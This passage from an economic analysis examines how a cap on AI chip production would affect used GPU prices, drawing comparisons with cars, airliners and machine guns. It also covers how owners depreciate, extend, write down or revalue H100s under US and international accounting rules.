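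The overnight doubling is therefore the best evidence of the ban's own effect, though it rests on one writer's account. It also fits the earlier argument that prices should jump as soon as buyers expect a cap. After the jump, the price of a gun that earns no rent has to rise at roughly the rate of return available elsewhere, or nobody would hold the gun as an investment. Most of the gain from a chip cap would likewise go to whoever owned the chips before buyers expected the cap.

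The stock has shrunk slowly, by about 1% a year if two estimates are right. A dealer told Davies that there were 250,000 machine guns in private hands in 1986, and an industry expert put the number at 182,000 in 2018. Retirement age means little here, because a registered gun is worth keeping even when it is badly worn. Rock Island Auction describes a Sten, a cheap British submachine gun from the Second World War, that sold for $8,050 despite gunshot damage.

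Buyers of such a gun pay mostly for its registration. Something similar could happen with GPUs if regulators let owners exchange each dead chip for a new one. A dead H100 would then be worth almost as much as the right to buy its replacement, and owners might prefer their oldest chips to fail.

### How the cases compare with GPUs

The three cases support the direction of the earlier projections. Used prices rose when supply fell and demand held up, and airlines, at least, kept old aircraft longer. But the cases cannot show how much chip values would rise, mainly because new chips improve much faster than new cars or aircraft.

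| | How fast new models improve | How long the good lasts | How long people expected the limit to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Slowly | Owners scrap about 4.5% a year | Under a year, as of January 2022 |
| Airliners | The latest generation uses at least 15% less fuel | About 24 years | Until 2031–2034 |
| Machine guns | Private owners cannot buy newer models | Many decades | Indefinitely |
| H100s under a cap | Computing has become about a third cheaper each year, but this would slow or stop | About ten years | Unknown |

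Fuel makes up 25% to 30% of an airline's operating costs, so a 15% fuel saving reduces those costs by about 4%. The A320neo came 28 years after the original A320. Buyers of AI chips have recently gained far more than 4% every year.

Nearly all of the increase in the price of cars and airliners came from scarcity, whereas much of the gain on GPUs would come from the end of obsolescence. If better models reduce the rent on an old airliner by 1% a year and it has 15 years left, stopping progress and keeping rents flat would make it worth about 6% more, at a discount rate of 10% and ignoring running costs. For an H100 with six years left, going from rents that fall 30% a year to flat rents would nearly triple its value. Applying the 46% rise in used-car prices to an H100 would miss most of that increase.

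The cut in supply would also be much larger for chips. After several years of missed deliveries, the airliner fleet is short by just under a fifth. A total ban on new chips would leave world computing capacity about 70% below its recent trend after only one year. This suggests that chip rents would rise more than airliner rents did, provided demand kept growing. But customers for computing may cut back more readily than people who need a car or a flight, and they could turn to uncapped hardware such as gaming GPUs. By contrast, many machine-gun buyers are collectors, who don't regard a semi-automatic rifle as a substitute.

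An H100 has fewer years than an airliner in which to earn scarcity rents, but its shorter life also makes the cap's permanence less important. A machine-gun owner needs the 1986 law to survive for as long as buyers want guns, while the owner of an H100 with six years left needs a cap to last only six years. If buyers expected the cap to last that long, they could value the chip as if the cap were permanent. If they expected repeal within a year, H100 prices might behave more like used-car prices in 2022, and an owner who wanted to profit from the cap would have to sell early.

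## Entering a longer life in the accounts, and the dispute over six-year schedules

A cap could double what an H100 is worth without changing its value in the owner's accounts. Companies record a chip at the price they paid and reduce that figure every year, and the amount left is the chip's book value. The yearly reduction, called depreciation, is an expense that lowers profit. Its size depends on the book life the owner chooses, and investors have been arguing about that choice since late 2025.

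### Straight-line depreciation

The large cloud companies generally use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

yearly charge = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ book life

The table applies this to a $40,000 GPU with no expected resale value. The last column uses Zeoli's estimate that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earned about $65,000 after running costs in its first three years.

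| Book life | Yearly charge | Book value after three years | Profit over the first three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $13,333 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Five years | $8,000 | $16,000 | $41,000 |
| Six years | $6,667 | $20,000 | $45,000 |

All three owners received the same cash, and each will have charged $40,000 against profit by the end of the sixth year. A longer book life raises profit in the early years and lowers it by the same amount later.

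A short book life doesn't always mean a high yearly charge. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, points out that a company planning to sell its equipment after three years should subtract the expected sale price from the cost before depreciating it. If a $40,000 GPU is expected to sell for $20,000, the yearly charge is $6,667, the same as if the company kept it for six years and then scrapped it.

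### Book lives at the main owners

The largest server owners used to spread the cost of their servers over three or four years, and most now use five or six. Parker compiles these changes from the hyperscalers' announcements and filings in *The Useful Life Question*. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes Microsoft's annual reports through the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* give the effect of its latest change.

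| Company | Book life of servers | Latest known change | Stated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | January 2025, from six to five for some equipment | 2025 depreciation up $1.4 billion, net income down $1.0 billion | Amazon |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | July 2022, from four to six | Operating income up about $3.7 billion in the first year (forecast) | Hudson Labs; Parker |
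| Alphabet | Six years | Start of 2023, from four | 2023 depreciation down $3.9 billion, net income up $3.0 billion | Parker |
| Meta | 5.5 years | January 2025, from five | 2025 depreciation down $2.92 billion, net income up $2.59 billion | Hudson Labs |
| Oracle | Six years, according to press summaries | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Parker |
| CoreWeave | Six years | January 2023, from five | 2023 expenses down $20 million | *2025 Annual Report* |
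| Nebius | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | – |

Most of these companies will publish their next annual reports in early 2027, and some of the lives could change then.

The effect on CoreWeave's profit looks small because the company was small at the time. It spent $2.9 billion on property and equipment in 2023 and $10.3 billion in 2025, so the same change would now add far more to its profit.

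Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had cost it $215.9 billion as of June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Spreading that sum over five years instead of six would add at most $7.2 billion to yearly depreciation, or about 4% of pre-tax profit. Spreading it over three years would add up to $36 billion, or 22%. These are upper limits because Microsoft already writes off some of this equipment faster and bought much of it partway through the year.

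### Burry's accusation and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle in November 2025 of depreciating their chips over too many years. He thought two to three years was realistic, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He calculated that this would overstate Oracle's 2028 profit by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

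Burry's total is plausible if the short lives are right. Cutting a book life from six years to three adds a sixth of the purchase price to each of the first three yearly depreciation charges. For the understatement to reach $176 billion over three years, companies would therefore need to hold, on average, about $350 billion of equipment less than three years old. At their latest year-ends, Microsoft and Amazon alone held servers and related equipment that had cost $388 billion, though some of it was older than that and much of it was not for AI. Parker still advises against relying on Burry's figure without a model that tracks each year's purchases at each company.

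Burry also called the practice a common fraud, a claim that is much harder to support. Under US accounting rules, a book life is an estimate of how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can legitimately choose different lives for the same GPU if one plans to replace it sooner. Cooper adds that a company gains little from choosing a life that is too long, because it will later have to explain a higher charge or a loss on early retirement.

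In January 2025 Amazon and Meta made opposite changes to the equipment lives used in their accounts. Amazon shortened the life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing faster technical progress, particularly in AI. It had extended the life of its servers from five years to six a year earlier. It also recorded charges of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, mostly on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta (2025) announced that it was extending lives to 5.5 years.

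Both companies said they had studied how long their equipment lasts, and auditors accepted both results. Parker concludes that the difference reflects how much judgement the rules allow. It could also reflect different uses, since Amazon rents computing power to customers who can switch to newer chips, while Meta mainly uses its computing power itself.

Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate their GPUs over four to six years, based on how long the chips last and how heavily they are used. This reply is partly circular, because Burry was disputing the periods that customers choose. CoreWeave pointed to H100 contracts that customers had renewed at close to the original price. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive.

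Rajgopal (2026) objects in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment was a bad one. An old GPU might be fully used but earn much less than its owner expected, so rents and resale prices are better evidence than utilisation.

### What later evidence says about six years

Rents in 2026 are evidence against a useful life of two or three years, at least for chips bought by 2023. If H100s from 2023 lasted only that long, they would have had little value left by 2026, but a one-year contract in March 2026 paid $2.35 an hour, almost six times the running cost, and rents were higher still in November.

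An argument similar to Burry's fared badly for the same reason. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates calculated that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year but lost over $4,400 in its fourth (Tully 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). He concluded that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. His calculation subtracts depreciation and the cost of capital as well as running costs.

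The same test gives a very different answer at 2026 rents. After a yearly depreciation charge of $6,667 and a 10% return on its remaining $20,000 of book value, an H100 that cost $40,000 would have lost about $700 a year at the one-year rent of October 2025, but made $3,300 at the March 2026 rent and $7,900 at November's $3.10. Even in October 2025, the owner had no reason to scrap it, because it still earned about $8,000 a year more than it cost to run.

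Resale prices also fit a six-year schedule fairly well. On that schedule, an H100 bought for $31,000 has a book value of $15,500 after three years, near the bottom of the $15,000–30,000 range of 2026 price estimates. A 40 GB A100 bought at its launch price in 2020 had a book value of zero by mid-2026, when similar ones still sold for about $1,900. But resale prices looked worse in late 2025, when National Law Review cited a report that three-year-old H100s sold for less than half the price of new ones.

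A chip's economic life also depends on future rents. If rents fall 30% a year, as in the earlier example, an H100 has five more years of economic life, or three if a new chip could make better use of its slot. An H100 bought in 2023 would therefore have a total economic life of six to eight years.

Six years therefore looks defensible for H100s and A100s, but these chips are a poor test of Burry's $176 billion figure because most of it concerns equipment bought since 2024. In June 2026, at least 38% of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software, by cost, was less than a year old. Buyers paid shortage prices for some of this newer equipment, and rents on the newest chips began to fall in November. Nobody will know for several years whether a six-year schedule is right for a Blackwell chip bought in 2026.

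### Why equal charges can mistime the cost

Zeoli argues instead that reported profits are too high now, even if six years is the right life. A GPU usually earns most in its first years, but straight-line depreciation spreads its cost evenly over all six, so profits are overstated early and understated later.

The size of the problem depends on how fast rents fall. The table spreads the cost of a $40,000 GPU over six years in proportion to its rent. The last column covers an owner whose purchases grow 60% a year, close to the recent growth in the cost of Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software.

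| Yearly fall in rents | First-year charge | Book value after three years | How much lower a growing owner's straight-line charges are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as straight-line) | $6,667 | $20,000 | 0% |
| 9% | $8,331 | $17,200 | 10% |
| 18% | $10,345 | $14,200 | 20% |
| 30% | $13,600 | $10,200 | 30% |

Straight-line depreciation would charge too little on new chips and too much on old ones. The two errors would cancel out for an owner whose purchases stayed level, but not for one that is growing quickly, because most of its chips are new.

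The 9% row matches the fall in one-year H100 rents up to March 2026, so an owner with contract customers probably reported depreciation charges about 10% too low. An owner that depended on the hourly market was closer to the 30% row. Zeoli's complaint is therefore better supported than Burry's, though the amount is smaller for most owners.

Companies could correct this without shortening any book life. US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including ones that charge more depreciation in the early years. The international standard for equipment, IAS 16, forbids schedules based directly on revenue but allows a company to charge a fixed percentage of the remaining book value each year, which also puts more of the depreciation in the early years.

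Cooper blames part of the mistiming on a difference between IAS 16, which requires a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, and US rules, which do not. For example, a $40,000 installation might consist of $30,000 of GPUs that last four years and $10,000 of power and cooling equipment that lasts twelve. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years, so depreciation on a single schedule is $6,667 a year. On separate schedules, it is $8,333 a year for the first four years.

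A cap would make straight-line depreciation look more cautious, because its equal yearly charges would match rents exactly if rents stayed flat and would come too early if rents rose. The owner's fleet would also grow more slowly or stop growing, so charging too little depreciation on new chips would matter less.

### What a longer life changes under US rules

An owner can extend the book life of its chips once it has good reason to expect to use them for longer. Under ASC 250, the US standard on accounting changes, this is a change in estimate, so the company applies it to the current and later periods without revising past profits. If the change is material, the company must disclose its effect on current income and earnings per share.

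After three years on a six-year schedule, a $40,000 GPU has $20,000 of book value left. An owner who then extends the GPU's total life to ten years spreads that $20,000 over the remaining seven, and the yearly charge falls from $6,667 to about $2,857.

| | Keep six years | Extend to ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Book value on the day of the change | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Charge in years four to six | $6,667 a year | $2,857 a year |
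| Charge in years seven to ten | None | $2,857 a year |
| Total still to charge | $20,000 | $20,000 |

For 10,000 GPUs, the extension adds $38 million a year to pre-tax profit for three years, or $114 million in all. It then reduces profit by $29 million a year for four years, which cancels the earlier gain. The extension itself brings in no cash. In the middle projection, the cap adds $379 million to the value of 10,000 H100s, but none of that gain enters the accounts on the day the cap begins.

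The new charge is also lower than the $4,000 a year that the owner would have charged throughout if it had chosen ten years at the start. It is too low because the owner charged too much of the cost in the first three years, which left too little for the last seven. Cooper regards this treatment of changed estimates as a bigger problem for investors than whether the estimates are honest.

Stockpiled chips would affect profit later still. Depreciation starts when a company puts equipment into service, so chips stored in a warehouse until a cap began would add nothing to the yearly charge during that time. Their book value would stay at the purchase price unless the company had to write them down.

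### Write-downs without write-ups

Under US rules, companies use the market value of equipment in their accounts mainly to record losses. ASC 360, the standard on equipment, requires a company to check for a loss when events suggest that it may not recover an asset's book value. The company first adds up the undiscounted cash it expects from using and eventually selling the asset. It writes the asset down to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay, only if that total is below book value.

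This test can miss a real loss. The GPU with $20,000 of book value is worth about $18,700 if it rents for $2.35 an hour and rents fall 30% a year. But its undiscounted cash flows add up to about $21,000, more than its book value, so the owner records no loss. At $1.70 an hour, they would add up to only about $12,400. The GPU would fail the test, and the owner would write it down to its fair value, perhaps about $11,100.

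Companies usually apply the test to groups of equipment, and a fixed-price contract can protect a group from a write-down when market rents fall. CoreWeave recorded no material write-downs from 2023 to 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

A write-down just before a cap would be permanent under ASC 360. If a rush of new chips pushed rents down to $1.70 and the owner wrote the GPU down to $11,100, it could not raise the book value again when the cap pushed rents back up. The owner would report a large loss, then unusually high profits, because it would have only $11,100 left to depreciate. International rules let companies reverse a write-down, but only up to the book value the chip would have had without it.

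The treaty itself could also cause a loss that doesn't appear in the accounts. In the middle projection, an H100 that inspectors kept switched off for three years would lose about half of its $67,000 value. It would still be worth more than its $20,000 book value, so a write-down would be unlikely.

### Revaluation under international rules

IAS 16 lets a company that reports under international rules keep equipment in the accounts at fair value instead, provided it can measure that value reliably. The company must then revalue every asset of the same class, not just those that have gained value, often enough to keep book values close to market values.

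If the three-year-old GPU had a market price of $50,000 under a cap and the company revalued it, its book value would rise from $20,000 to $50,000. The $30,000 gain would normally go to shareholders' equity without passing through profit. With seven years left, the yearly depreciation charge would be $7,143, compared with $2,857 if the company extended the life without revaluing, so revaluation would lower reported profit in each of those years.

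It would also mean that repealing the cap could lower the company's equity. If governments ended the cap after a year and the price fell to $25,000, the company would have to reduce the book value by about $17,900. It would deduct this amount from the earlier $30,000 gain, so profit would not fall unless the price dropped much further.

The requirement for reliable measurement could rule out revaluation, since most published GPU prices are only asking prices. A cap might lead to more sales and better price records, or a treaty might restrict sales so tightly that few prices were available. In any case, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave could not revalue their chips this way, because they report under US rules.

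### Where the hidden gain would appear

An owner that sold the GPU for $50,000 when its book value was $20,000 would immediately report a profit of $30,000. But loan agreements prevent some neoclouds from selling their GPU servers, and a hyperscaler that needed the computing power would have no reason to sell.

After a takeover, the gain would appear in the buyer's accounts. CoreWeave records the equipment and other assets of businesses it acquires at estimated fair value, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A buyer doing the same would record the example GPU at $50,000 and, if it expected seven more years of use, charge $7,143 a year in depreciation. An identical GPU that the buyer already owned would stay on its books at $20,000.

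Lenders may ignore a rise in the chips' market value. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's lenders agreed to a schedule that depreciates its GPUs in a straight line to zero over six years. A lender that valued its collateral this way would count a $40,000 GPU as $20,000 after three years and as nothing after six, even if the GPU would sell for more than its original price. To borrow against the scarcity value, the owner would need to renegotiate or find a lender that accepts market appraisals.

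Share prices could reflect the gain long before profits did, since investors can estimate future rents themselves. Investors would have to be careful with ratios based on book value, though. In the first year of the middle projection, the $20,000 GPU would earn about $12,400 after running costs, and $9,500 after the reduced depreciation charge. That is a 48% return on its book value but 14% on the $67,000 it might be worth. A newcomer paying the market price for chips would earn far less than 48%.

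An owner that relied on reported profit could also pay out too much to shareholders. Rajgopal notes that when replacement costs rise, depreciation no longer covers the cost of new equipment. Over ten years the owner would set aside $40,000 in depreciation for each GPU. If a cap had pushed the price of a replacement to $100,000 and the owner had paid out all its profits, its fleet would shrink.

### How to judge an extension

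A cap would give companies a plausible reason to lengthen book lives, even if their own chips would not last any longer. The best evidence of whether a longer life is justified would be the company's own retirement record. If many servers are still running with a book value of zero, the old book life was probably too short. Repeated losses on early retirement, like Amazon's in 2024, suggest that it was too long.

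Company disclosures often make this hard to check. Amazon (2026) reports that the servers and networking equipment it held at the end of 2025 had cost $172.5 billion, but that total includes fully depreciated equipment and does not separate AI chips from ordinary servers. Parker would ask companies for the life of each main type of equipment, the date of the latest study and the effect on future profits. US auditing standards already require auditors to test the data and assumptions behind such estimates, but investors rarely see that work.

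The new life should also fit the company's other plans. If the company intends to replace its H100s as soon as its share of the quota arrives, it can't also expect to use them for ten years, unless it explains how it will use the old chips. An extension beyond ten years would need new evidence, because owners have not run data-centre GPUs for that long.

The cap might also be repealed. If the chance of repeal is 20% each year, the cap has only a 21% chance of lasting the seven years in the example. A ten-year life is hard to justify if it depends on the cap surviving throughout. Eight years is easier to defend, because an H100 bought in 2023 could cover its running costs for that long even if rents fell 30% a year, provided its slot has no better use.

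The treaty's restrictions on training, or orders to switch chips off, could shorten the time a company expects to use its existing chips, even as fewer new ones arrived. A company's estimate of useful life would be one-sided if it cited the production limit but ignored these other measures.

Longer book lives can reduce reported capital spending as well as depreciation. In July 2026 Microsoft said it was extending the lives of its data centres and office buildings from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). More of its future data-centre leases would count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of reported capital spending, because each lease would cover a smaller share of the building's life. Longer lives for GPUs could have a similar effect, though Microsoft's change did not cover servers. A five-year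 lease covers 83% of a six-year life but only half of a ten-year one, so a company that leased its GPUs could report lower capital spending for the same machines.
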